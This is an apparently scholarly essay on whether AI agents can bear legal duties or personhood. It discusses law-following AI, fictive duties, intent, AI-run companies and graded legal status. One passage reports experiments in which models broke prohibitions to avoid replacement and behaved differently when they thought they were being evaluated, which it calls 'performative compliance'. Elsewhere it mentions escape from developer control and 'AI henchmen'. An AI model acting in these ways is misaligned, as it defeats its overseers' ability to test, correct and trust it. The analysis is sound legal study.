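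The attributivist view is more useful for the charge of knowingly disobeying the police, where no human knew about the barrier. If knowledge is something the law attributes, a legislature could attribute the robot's detection of the barrier to the company, much as the law already treats what some employees know as known to their employer. The company would then have known about the closure for legal purposes, though none of its staff did. Hage could accept this if it made companies more careful. Morse's account supports it less, because the staff had no opportunity to use their capacity to respond to a barrier that only the robot had detected.

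## The view that machines able to reason about law can have duties without rights

A legislature could give the robot itself a duty to stop, rather than attribute its detection of the barrier to the company. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents such duties, about as broad as those humans have. They also want the law, at least where the stakes are high, to require developers and users to make sure their agents obey. They take no position on whether agents should have rights.

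A language model can read a statute in ordinary English and apply it to a case. Engineers therefore need not translate each rule into code, as earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly assumed they would have to. The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though its authors suspect that a legal definition should cover less capable agents too. The pre-publication version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) adds that agents need not obey every law, and that the argument for the proposal is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

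### Legal actors

O'Keefe and his co-authors call an entity a "legal actor" if the law recognises it as capable of actions of its own and imposes duties on it. A court can then decide whether its actions violate those duties. Delivery robots in Texas do not qualify, because the duties there fall on the business that runs them.

Both conditions describe what the law does, so a legislature could make even a ladder a legal actor by statute. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the status makes sense for an AI agent because it can work out what the law requires and change its behaviour accordingly. They agree with Aquinas and Austin that a duty needs an addressee who can understand the rule, and they think some machines now can. They drop the further requirement that the addressee have free will.

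### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on something without giving it rights, since the law already protects infants, people in comas, corpses and rivers while expecting little or nothing of them.

That combination has an ugly precedent in slavery, which they acknowledge in a footnote and reject as a model. Enslaved people had legal duties but no rights. The footnote suggests that nothing has had this status since abolition, because humans are the only natural beings who respond to legal reasoning and the law now recognises that all humans should have rights.

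This explains the history, but it does not settle what to do about machines. If people deserve rights because they can reason about law, then a machine that can reason about law deserves them too, and the proposal repeats the old injustice. If people deserve rights because they have interests, as the interest theory suggests, a machine without interests could have duties without rights, and nobody would be wronged. The proposal therefore depends on the second explanation being right and on AI agents having no interests that the law ought to protect. It leaves the second point open, and adds that once agents matter to the economy and to social life, people may find it hard to keep withholding rights from them.

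Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies existing duty-bearers that are not legal persons. Spanish law has a category of "entities without legal personhood", which includes investment funds, communities of flat owners and estates that no heir has yet accepted. Each has its own tax number, can hold assets and can be sued in its own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly through a manager or trustee. Hernandez Delgado suggests that an AI agent could join the Spanish category, with a human representative and a separate pool of assets, such as a prepaid computing budget, for paying fines.

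These examples show that courts can manage duties for something that is not officially a person. They are weaker evidence for duties without rights, because an entity that holds assets has at least one right, whatever Spanish law calls it. They are also weak evidence for the first condition of legal actorship. An investment fund acts only on a human manager's decisions, whereas an AI agent would be given duties because it acts when no human is deciding.

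In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge, at a workshop hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a repeated worry that duties without any rights would be unworkable. To decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to give it a lawyer, an appeal and the defences a human could raise. The proceedings say this "seems correct", but that an agent could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

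The concession may go too far. A defence can limit a duty without giving anyone a right. If the robot crosses the police line to avoid hitting a child, a court could find that its duty to stop had an exception for emergencies. The company could make that argument to the court, just as an owner could defend goods when the state brought an action against them. The robot has a right to counsel only if an unfair verdict would wrong it.

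### The knife that could retract its blade

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that AI systems are tools, and nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. They accept this about ordinary knives, but they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, it would be "perfectly reasonable to require it to do so".

The example is less decisive than it sounds, because a rule that knives must retract might only require knife makers to make them retractable. Florida requires delivery robots to have brakes, and no one concludes from this that the robots have a duty to brake.

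A retracting knife would be much harder to specify than a brake, though, because it would have to distinguish murder from surgery, cooking and self-defence. No knife maker could list every case in advance, so the knife would have to judge for itself, and an inspector would have to check whether it judged as the law does. The law of homicide would then be the standard for the knife's behaviour as well as the owner's. This is a good reason to evaluate the knife by that law, but it is less clear whether the knife also needs a duty of its own.

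Critics at the workshop feared that such duties would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that describing agents as actors makes it clearer that developers are creating a new kind of actor and sending it out into the world. Developers, they say, should then have their own duty to make sure it follows the law. They also argue that without duties for agents, a company could replace an employee who has legal duties with software that has none.

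Employment law supports this reply, since a driver's duty to drive carefully has never stopped injured people from suing the driver's employer. But that protection comes from the rule that makes the employer liable, and a legislature would have to write such a rule for AI agents too. According to the New York State Senate's copy of the final bill, New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, leaves a developer free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a disaster. If AI agents became legal actors, a developer's lawyers would probably argue that its own model was such an "entity."

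### Actual and fictive duties

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, begins with a problem for his own proposal, which is that telling an AI system to follow the law is currently like telling a cow to follow it, because no law applies to either. Lawmakers could solve this by imposing actual duties on AI agents. An agent could then violate a competition statute as literally as Jane Doe could. The alternative, which O'Keefe calls fictive, is to say that an agent "broke the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Under this approach the agent has no duty, and the phrase is only shorthand.

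The fictive approach is attractive because it requires no new kind of legal entity. It is also probably what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed a copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. A court may be unable to try the King of England, but anyone can ask whether his conduct would be lawful if he were not immune.

California and New York have both taken the fictive approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The plans must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines by what a model might do in a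 single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys over a billion dollars of property. One such risk is that the model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, which brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Only developers have duties under it, and they pay penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other organisations, and does not mention AI. So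 a model that drained thousands of bank accounts would commit no theft in New York, and the law of theft would only help determine what its developer should have planned for and reported.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites both statutes to support a stronger claim, that AI agents are "de facto subjects of law" whatever their legal classification. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder leaves market research, product design and investor forecasts to AI agents. The agents might ignore a website's terms of service or mislead investors, and Kolt argues that in practice they will either comply with the law or violate it. But the two statutes assign a model neither duties nor rights, so Kolt's agents remain legal objects whose behaviour people can compare with rules for humans.

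#### Where the comparison with humans fails

O'Keefe's main complaint is that AI agents will increasingly do things that no human could do. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies, negotiate with hundreds of people at once and then erase its own memory. Suppose a thousand copies of one agent each buy a few shares, and together they push up the price. A thousand people who did this by agreement might be guilty of conspiracy, but one person acting alone would have nobody to conspire with. A court that asks what a human would have been guilty of must therefore first decide how many people to compare the copies to.

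The fictive approach also cannot handle laws that apply only to machines. If a statute required AI agents to announce that they are not human, no human could violate it, so comparing an agent to a human would never show that the agent had violated it. O'Keefe also points out that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one. An agent with no duties commits no wrongs for which the company could be liable in this way.

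Legislators can get around much of this. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks separately from crimes that a human might commit. It also lists a model's escape from its developer's control, which has no human equivalent. The drafters described the behaviour and gave the developer duties concerning it. A legislature could do the same for announcements by AI agents, and O'Keefe concedes that it could extend employers' liability to fictive wrongs.

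The comparison has another weakness, which the wording of both statutes hides. Conduct alone is never murder or theft, as the case of the mistaken umbrella shows. To decide whether a model's conduct would be theft if a human had done it, a court has to give the imaginary human a state of mind, which it must either take from the model or make up.

#### Where actual duties fail

Actual duties would help a prosecutor bring the charge of knowingly disobeying the police, because there would be an offender that had detected the barrier. The company might then be liable for the robot's wrong as it would be for a courier's. But identifying the offender could be difficult, since a single language model may steer every robot in the fleet and the company may replace it before the trial. O'Keefe accepts that courts would need a doctrine for deciding when several copies of a model count as one actor.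 Courts have never needed such a doctrine for humans, and with fictive duties they would need it only for cases like the thousand buyers.

State laws against AI personhood have also made it harder to impose duties on robots. In Tennessee, for example, an offence that applies to "any person" would not apply to a robot. O'Keefe could reply that having a duty does not by itself make a robot a legal person. But he also argues that legal actorship has the advantage of making rights easier to add later, and the legislators who voted for these laws would see that as a reason to refuse the first duty.

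For serious and familiar crimes, the fictive approach gives regulators most of what they need. Actual duties are more useful when a company's liability depends on whether the agent committed a wrong, or when a machine's behaviour has no human counterpart and no existing rule covers it.

### A false statement about a van

Both approaches have to deal with the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues take their example from the *Model Penal Code*, which criminalises making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. The speaker must know that the statement is false or be reckless about it.

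Suppose an AI agent selling a used van for a company writes to a buyer that the battery is new, and the buyer sends a deposit. According to the service log, the battery is seven years old. Did the agent know that the battery wasn't new?

One possible answer treats knowledge and intention as functional states, meaning states defined by what they do. On this view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. If the agent would have praised the tyres to a buyer who cared about tyres, it was aiming at the deposit, whether or not it felt anything. This account fits everyday talk about intentions better than it fits the *Model Penal Code*, which refers to consciousness and awareness. A court would have to read those words functionally too, or a legislature would have to change them.

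Courts could also rely on objective signs, as they mostly do with people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent "knows" any information it received as input while doing the task, much as a company has notice of what is in its own records. Under this rule, the agent knew about the battery if the log was among the documents the company gave it. The rule is easy to apply but harsher than the one for humans, since a salesman who had the log in his briefcase and never read it would not know. A model may similarly receive a thousand pages and leave one of them unused. The most useful sign of intent is probably what the company told the agent to do.

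The agent may have left a better clue in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This record might include a remark that the battery is old but that the buyer will pay for a new one. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. An incriminating record is much more informative than a clean one, which they advise against treating as proof of innocence because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

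Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, might eventually reduce this uncertainty. Researchers hope to learn from a model's internal workings whether it foresaw a result and whether it treated that result as a reason to act. Until researchers can do this reliably, O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges and juries weigh all the evidence together, including the agent's instructions, its usual behaviour and what its owner tolerated. They borrow this approach from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed it for inferring the intentions of companies.

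Lawmakers could instead rewrite the offence so that it has no mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues call their version "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the offence for humans. An agent would commit it by making the false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected harm to result. The two offences come apart when the agent is merely careless:

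| What happened | Original offence | Offence with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the log to decide what to hide | Committed, if the agent can know things | Committed |
| The agent had the log but never checked it | Committed only if it consciously ignored a risk | Probably committed |
| A previous owner had forged the log | Not committed | Not committed |

The rewritten offence is stricter for machines than the original is for humans. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is acceptable, because the public has more reason to care about harmful false statements by AI agents than about whether the agents are morally culpable. Their argument is convincing as long as a conviction brings the agent no stigma or suffering. But the rewritten offence still presupposes that the agent could have taken more care. It is also unclear what a reasonable person with an AI agent's cognitive abilities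 would be like, since no such person is known.

Some at the workshop doubted that human behaviour is the right benchmark, because machines can and should outperform humans at many tasks. Diamantis has proposed that an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and machines doing the same thing. This test avoids imagining a strange person and would be sensible for a fleet of delivery robots, but an injury rate cannot show whether one statement about one van was unreasonable.

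The workshop also asked participants how the law should treat mental states. A realist tries to find out what state the subject was actually in, as the subject experienced it, while an interpretivist attributes the state that best explains the behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Participants split evenly between the two views for humans, but most chose some form of interpretivism for AI systems, although, according to Lawfare, many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

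A show of hands among scholars who had come to discuss law-following AI is weak evidence of what lawyers in general believe. Presumably some participants changed their minds because they thought that there is a fact about what a human defendant was thinking, but that a machine has no experience to discover and the law needs an answer anyway. If courts adopted both views, "intent" would mean different things in trials of humans and trials of machines. A human who insisted that he had honestly misread the log could be right even if all the evidence was against him, but the van-selling agent could not, because on the interpretivist view its intention is whatever the evidence best supports.

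### Can anyone build in obedience?

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build obedience to the law into AI agents, rather than expecting the agents to obey just because the law requires it. They cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed that design can control behaviour without any threat of punishment. For example, a speed bump slows even drivers who have never read the traffic code.

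O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. A henchman may look very law-abiding, like the drug smuggler in the pre-publication version who keeps carefully to the speed limit. Human organisations are partly protected against illegal orders because employees have legal duties of their own and may refuse. A government staffed by henchmen would lose that protection. A law-following agent would instead act like someone who accepts the law as a standard, an attitude that Hart called the internal point of view. They think engineers can aim for this behaviour even if nobody knows whether the agent has that attitude.

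Hernandez Delgado finds the legal half of the proposal workable but doubts the technical half. She asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If an order forbids vehicles to pass a barrier, a robot that follows the letter might drive around it through someone's garden. To follow the spirit, the robot has to work out what the police were trying to achieve, and she argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that following the law was supposed to avoid. Her argument somewhat overstates the difficulty. Courts regularly work out the purposes of statutes, and although they often disagree, their disagreements are narrower than those about morality in general, and an appeal can end them.

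Her more serious doubt is whether obedience would last. In experiments that Anthropic, an AI developer, published in 2025, models sometimes broke explicit prohibitions to reach a goal or avoid replacement, and other researchers found models that behaved differently when they believed they were being evaluated. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys during tests and stops when oversight weakens. A certificate issued before an agent is deployed would then prove little, so she wants regulators to keep monitoring and retesting. She also observes that the legal system has never assumed that people will always obey. Her standard for an AI agent is a professional who generally obeys the law and is caught after occasionally breaking a rule.

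O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents will not follow the law by default, and they do not want perfect obedience either. It is often unclear what the law requires, so an agent that refused every action of doubtful legality would be useless, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. An agent could predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge. But this would give judges unusual power, because one eccentric ruling by a single district judge could immediately change how every law-following agent in the country read a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such cases first.

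### Addressed by the rule or built to match it

If engineers produced a robot that never disobeyed, one could argue that no rule addresses it and that its makers have merely built it to match the rules. Sheppard's view that acknowledging a reason requires some capacity to disregard it supports this argument. If the robot cannot break the law, forbidding it to do something seems as pointless as forbidding a rock to fall.

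But never disobeying is different from being unable to disobey. There may never be any chance that an honest shop assistant will steal from the till, yet the law of theft still applies to her. How the robot comes to comply matters more.

Two robots might both stay below a new speed limit of four miles an hour for different reasons. The first has a motor that cannot go any faster. If the city raises the limit to six, the robot will not speed up until a mechanic replaces the motor. The second could go faster, but it reads the city's notices and keeps to whatever limit they announce. If the city raises the limit, it speeds up the same afternoon, and if the city closes a road, it works out whether the closure applies to robots. Engineers built both robots, but only the second uses the content of the rule to guide its behaviour. This makes it much closer to Aquinas's rational subject than the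 first, whose behaviour merely matches the rule.

A conservative can reply that the engineers chose to make the second robot obedient, so any choice was theirs. This counts against calling the robot's obedience a choice, but it concerns only where the robot's disposition came from, not whether a rule can guide the robot. If the obedience is not a choice, then a rule could guide an addressee that had no choice about following it, which would undermine the claim that only beings who choose can take a rule as a reason.

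The perfectly obedient robot nonetheless gives lawmakers very little reason to impose an actual duty on it. It would never commit a breach, so no court would have to attribute one to it or decide whether the company should pay. Its makers would need a standard to build towards, but fictive duties could supply that. An actual duty is useful only if the robot can read the closure notice, understand it, and sometimes drive on because lunch is due at noon. Hernandez Delgado's doubts about engineering therefore give us less reason to expect that agents will follow the law, but more reason to treat them as legal actors.

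## The view that legal status does not depend on choice

A delivery company has no mind and cannot itself read a closure notice, though its staff can. The law nonetheless gives it duties, lets it own robots and allows injured people to sue it. Some lawyers conclude that being a legal subject has never required the ability to choose. On this functional view, legislators made companies legal persons because it was useful, and they could do the same for robots if that served a purpose.

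*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) describes a 1250 commentary on church law in which Pope Innocent IV explained how a monastery could have rights. He treated it as a *persona ficta*, an artificial person, and stressed that its rights differed in kind from those of humans because it had no soul.

A company's separate legal status lets the business outlive its founders, keeps its assets apart from theirs and gives people a single defendant to sue. A robot with a similar status could hold a fund for accident victims, who would not have to work out whether the owner, programmer or camera maker was at fault. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further. They would give highly capable AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, because a system that can trade with humans has something to lose by fighting them.

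None of these purposes requires the machine to choose anything. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but he thinks that no legal system has to and that all should refrain for now.

### Who chooses for a company

As Brożek and Jakubiec point out, there are always people behind a company. When a company signs a lease, a director reads it and decides to sign, and the law treats her decision as the company's. Chesterman describes three theories of what a company is: a group of people who have agreed to act as one, a creature of the state, or something that acquires interests and an identity of its own. Even on the last theory, a company acts through human beings. So when a rule that presupposes choice applies to a company, there is someone who can follow it.

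If a legislature made a delivery robot a legal person, someone or something would have to decide whether to settle a claim against it, renew its insurance or appeal against a fine. If a human manager decides, the new legal person is in effect a small company that owns a robot, which any lawyer could set up today. If the robot decides, the analogy with ordinary companies no longer helps, because humans make decisions for those companies, and so it matters again whether a robot can choose.

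Alexander and colleagues show that rivers and religious idols also depend on people, though they seem to be better precedents than corporations because they have no directors or shareholders. Representatives of the Māori and of the government act for the Whanganui River, and human caretakers sue on behalf of Hindu idols. Ecuador lets any citizen sue on behalf of its ecosystems. So something that can't choose can be a legal person, but it seems to need somebody to choose on its behalf.

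### Creating a person and recognising one

Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that the law creates from persons that it recognises. They call a company's status "fictional personhood", where "fictional" means made, not unreal. A state creates a company, decides which rights to give it and can later dissolve it. A human being exists before the state registers the birth, and the birth certificate only records that fact. Alexander and colleagues call recognition as a person in one's own right "legal identity", and under international law it brings basic rights that a state cannot take away.

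Infants belong in the second group, which makes them an awkward example for the functional view. Parents act for a newborn, but she would be a person even if nobody did, and a state that refused to register her would wrong her. She is a legal subject although she cannot choose, but it does not follow that legislators can grant legal status merely because it is convenient.

According to Alexander and colleagues, creating a fictional person means appointing people to act for it. Declaring a robot a person without appointing anyone would achieve nothing, unless the robot were already a person in its own right. A monarch can make a person a knight, they argue, but nobody can confer personhood in the same way, because only a person can take on such a role.

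They also doubt that fictional personhood would satisfy people who regard a robot as a companion. Someone may want to leave her house to the robot that looked after her. A company set up around the robot could inherit the house, but the robot would still be an object, with no right even to control the company. A court could dissolve the company whenever public policy required it. They point out that the remedy for slavery was to free the slaves, and that creating companies with controlling interests in them would not have been a remedy.

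They propose legal identity for a robot like this, if it has the right nature. A state could issue an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, much as states adopted passports around the First World War. They would reserve legal identity for some future systems and think the law should keep treating the chatbots of 2025 as objects.

The ability to choose becomes relevant again here. Alexander and colleagues report near consensus that a being is a person if it is both sentient and able to act on moral reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats the philosopher John Rawls's two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good life, as comparable in importance to sentience. A machine would need more than usefulness to be recognized on such grounds.

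Officials would also need a test. Alexander and colleagues are encouraged by the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed deeply about who counts as a refugee but still agreed on a definition that has lasted 75 years. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the drafters did not have to decide whether refugees were people.

Fictional personhood has a clear practical advantage, because the founders of a company can write down which software and hardware belong to it. But it is hard to say which individual a certificate would identify, since a single AI system may run on servers in several cities and its developer may update it every month.

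### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for new rules on robotics. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had led the work. Most of the options for liability were conventional, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The last option for the Commission to consider was creating, in the long run, a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

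Alexander and colleagues describe the aim as practical. If nobody could trace an accident to a particular human's fault, there would still be a legal person to compensate the victim. But the phrase "electronic persons" suggested much more, and in 2018, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts signed an open letter against the idea.

The letter's signatories objected that machines lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. This is a weak objection to a scheme for paying accident victims, since companies have no self-awareness either. The signatories had a better argument about the available legal models. Robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity. Robots with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them, and a trust would need a human trustee. Under any of these models, the Parliament would either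 give robots far more rights than it intended or still rely on humans.

Chesterman adds that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay. This would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. If the manufacturer had to give the car money first, compulsory insurance would achieve the same result without creating a new kind of legal person.

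The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, and in 2024 the European Union revised its product liability rules to cover software. Manufacturers and other businesses therefore remain responsible for compensating people harmed by defective robots. The idea failed mainly because more ordinary legal tools could provide compensation, not because anyone had established what robots can choose.

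### A company with no human members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, began to argue that existing US law might let software run a company that no human owns. His route uses the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners are called members, and a contract known as the operating agreement governs how it is run. The route has three steps:

1. A woman sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
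2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program determines.
3. She leaves the company, which continues to exist without any members.

The company, not the program, would be the legal person, and the program's outputs would count as the company's decisions because of the agreement. Bayern's argument therefore doesn't require the program to choose in any deep sense, and an agreement could make a company's decisions depend on the roll of a die in the same way.

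One objection is that a company may not be able to survive without members. The model statute on which many states based their LLC laws dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, but another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that courts were unlikely to read the statutes that way. Bayern also suggested setting up two companies that are each other's only member, so that neither would ever lack one. A judge might well treat this as an evasion of the rule, and no court appears to have ruled on either approach.

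Even if the route works, once the woman has left, no member can amend the agreement if the program starts to make bad decisions. The owners of an ordinary business can dismiss a bad manager or change the rules, but here a regulator or a court would have to intervene. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who thought Bayern was probably right about the law, warned in 2018 that criminals would find such companies attractive. The state bans on AI personhood might not stop such companies, because the legal person would be a company, and Idaho's ban expressly protects existing kinds of business.

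Some governments now want to let AI run companies openly. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that a supervised trial would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and be sued through its own legal entity. In October, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, wrote that it raised a big question about transparency.

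Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for AI-operated businesses in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). That headline slightly overstates the bill. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary companies, whose founders normally risk only what they invest. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still feared that the law would make Argentina a laboratory of impunity. But victims could pursue the promoter, while Bayern's company would leave them no human to pursue.

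### Statuses between thing and person

Bayern's route gives a program the use of a company, with every right that companies have. Other lawyers have looked for a more limited status, and some found a model in Roman law. A Roman slave was property and could own nothing, but his master could let him manage a fund, the *peculium*, and trade with it. According to Alexander and colleagues, under early Roman law no one could sue the slave, which caused difficulties as slaves took on more business. Roman officials later let his trading partners sue the master, normally only up to the value of the fund. Chesterman notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo both see a model for AI in this arrangement, in which the slave was more than an agent but not a legal person.

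German law has a doctrine of partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), under which something can be a legal subject for some purposes but not others. An unborn child, for example, can inherit if it is later born alive. In 2020 the legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer proposed applying the doctrine to AI agents, making them legal subjects only as far as their work for their users required. An agent could then represent its user in making a contract, as a human employee can.

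Diana Mocanu developed this idea in 2022 into what she calls gradient legal personhood. She starts from Visa Kurki's theory that legal personhood is a bundle of separate elements, such as owning property, suing and being liable. Legislators could give different machines different parts of the bundle, so that legal status would range by degrees from thing to person.

In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) would base a machine's legal status on its scores on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. Each score is minimal, moderate or deep, and together they place the machine in one of three tiers. "Confined Actors", such as factory arms, have hardly any social role and remain products. "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, have at least a moderate social role. "Integrated Agents" score as deep on all four dimensions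 and set their own long-term goals, so Ning and Ding would give them a limited form of legal personhood modelled on that of companies.

| Status | What the robot could do | What it could owe | What it could own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman *peculium* | Trade with a fund set aside by its owner | Nothing a court would enforce against it; its owner pays, up to the value of the fund | Nothing; the fund belongs to its owner |
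| German partial capacity | Make contracts on behalf of its user | Only what its work requires; the user is liable for breaches | Nothing, unless legislators add this |
| Mocanu's graded personhood | Whatever legislators choose for its type | Duties to match its powers | Property, if its bundle includes ownership |
| Ning and Ding's middle tier | Have standing in disputes about its main relationships | Some duties of care, though most fall on its maker and operator | No property, but protection against arbitrary deactivation |
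| Ning and Ding's top tier | Make binding agreements | Duties of its own, and liability for what it does | Property, if its particular set of rights includes it |

Alexander and colleagues think that such hybrids are likely to fail because they combine two structures with different rationales. They cite the confusion that slavery caused in Roman and American law, and the position of women in Canada, who gained the federal vote in 1918 but until 1929 did not count as "persons" who could sit in the Senate. These arrangements were unstable largely because the people concerned were persons in every sense that mattered, and they or others could say so. A partial status for a machine with no interests would not be unjust in this way. It might still be complicated, but the German examples suggest that lawyers can manage the complexity.

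### A vacuum cleaner, a delivery robot and a trading agent

With graded statuses, the law can treat robots differently according to what they can do. For example, it could distinguish between a robot vacuum cleaner, a delivery robot and an AI agent that trades shares for an investment firm.

A robot vacuum cleaner needs no legal status, since it makes no contracts and the owner can complain to the manufacturer if it burns the carpet. But Ning and Ding point out that a cleaning robot may become an elderly person's main companion even if its hardware stays the same. They would reassess a machine's status after major updates, after a period such as twelve months, or when users report that a relationship has changed. The robot might then be protected from being switched off when its manufacturer discontinues the product. They admit that the purpose is to protect the human. A legislature could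 do this more simply by requiring the manufacturer to keep the service running, and the robot would remain an object in law.

A delivery robot may come closer to choosing, as when it weighs a police barrier against a deadline, but it has little use for rights. The main legal problem it raises is that it might injure someone. A fund like the *peculium* would give the injured person something to claim from, but it would also cap the claim. Roman merchants could tolerate the cap because they could refuse to trade with a slave whose fund looked too small. A pedestrian cannot check the size of a robot's fund before the robot hits her, so insurance and a liable company protect her better.

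The trading agent has the best claim to a partial status, although it may never interact with a person. Chesterman argues that it needs none, because US statutes already make contracts made by software binding, and a program's mistake binds its user as a slip of the pen binds a writer. These rules settle whether there is a contract, but not what the user knew, which is the question that divided the judges in *Quoine*. Under the German code, when a representative makes a contract, the representative's knowledge is generally what counts. If an AI agent counted as a representative, a court could ask what information the agent had about the price, instead of looking for a programmer who foresaw the trade.

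Ning and Ding's tiers would produce the opposite ranking. A companion robot for one household would receive some rights, while a trading program that could move a whole market might rank beside a factory arm because it has no social life. Ning and Ding acknowledge that their scheme may need different measures for trading systems, which suggests that no single scale will work. Attachment is a good reason to protect a companion robot's owner from losing the robot, but it is irrelevant to whether a trading program's knowledge should count in court.

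### Whether limited rights would stay limited

Bertolini and Episcopo do not rule out a functional status for machines, but they set a demanding condition. They regard robots as objects by nature, because even an advanced machine pursues ends that humans have given it. Anyone who wants to treat a machine as a subject must therefore show what good this would do in the case of that particular type of machine, rather than argue about "robots" or "AI" in general. The trading agent might meet this condition, but the vacuum cleaner would not.

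Chesterman is more worried about what companies would do with the new status. People created the company partly to limit what investors could lose, and courts already have to look behind companies used as a cover for fraud. If an AI system were a legal person, engineers could build it to act independently and then disclaim responsibility for it. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) explains that owners could also spread their business over many poorly funded entities. Chesterman would rather require strict oversight and security for possible harms. Where a company structure is useful for an AI system, he would apply the rules that already bind other companies.

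Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, accept that robot rights would resemble company rights more than human rights, but they see this as a reason to oppose robot rights. They argue that the most important effect of company rights has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters. Their objection applies to the whole functional view, because that view treats the company as a success worth copying.

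Hoel and Aguirre, a neuroscientist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, predict that granting AI almost any rights would lead to more. They reject natural personhood for current systems because, they argue, it requires a unified and lasting consciousness that these systems lack. But they are just as concerned about AI-run companies. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel argues that an AI system running a company "inherits" the rights that companies have accumulated over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Unlike companies, AI systems can also plead for further rights. If they could vote, copies of them could soon outnumber human voters.

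A manager uses a company's rights but does not inherit them. A human chief executive who approves a political donation uses the company's right to free speech, and she loses access to that right when the owners dismiss her. An AI manager would be in the same position if the company had owners who could dismiss it. Hoel's warning is therefore much more serious for a company without members than for one with a human in charge.

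The slippery-slope argument has some historical support. The US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection for companies' election spending in 2010 and recognised religious freedom for some privately held companies in 2014. But in the 2014 case the Court reasoned that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the people who owned and controlled it, and this reasoning does not apply to a company that no people own or control. Companies have gained other rights but still cannot vote in federal elections, so the example of cloned voters seems remote there, though less so in local elections. Some Delaware towns, such as Fenwick Island, let companies that own property vote, and in a 2018 referendum in the Delaware city of Newark, one manager cast many votes on behalf of companies.

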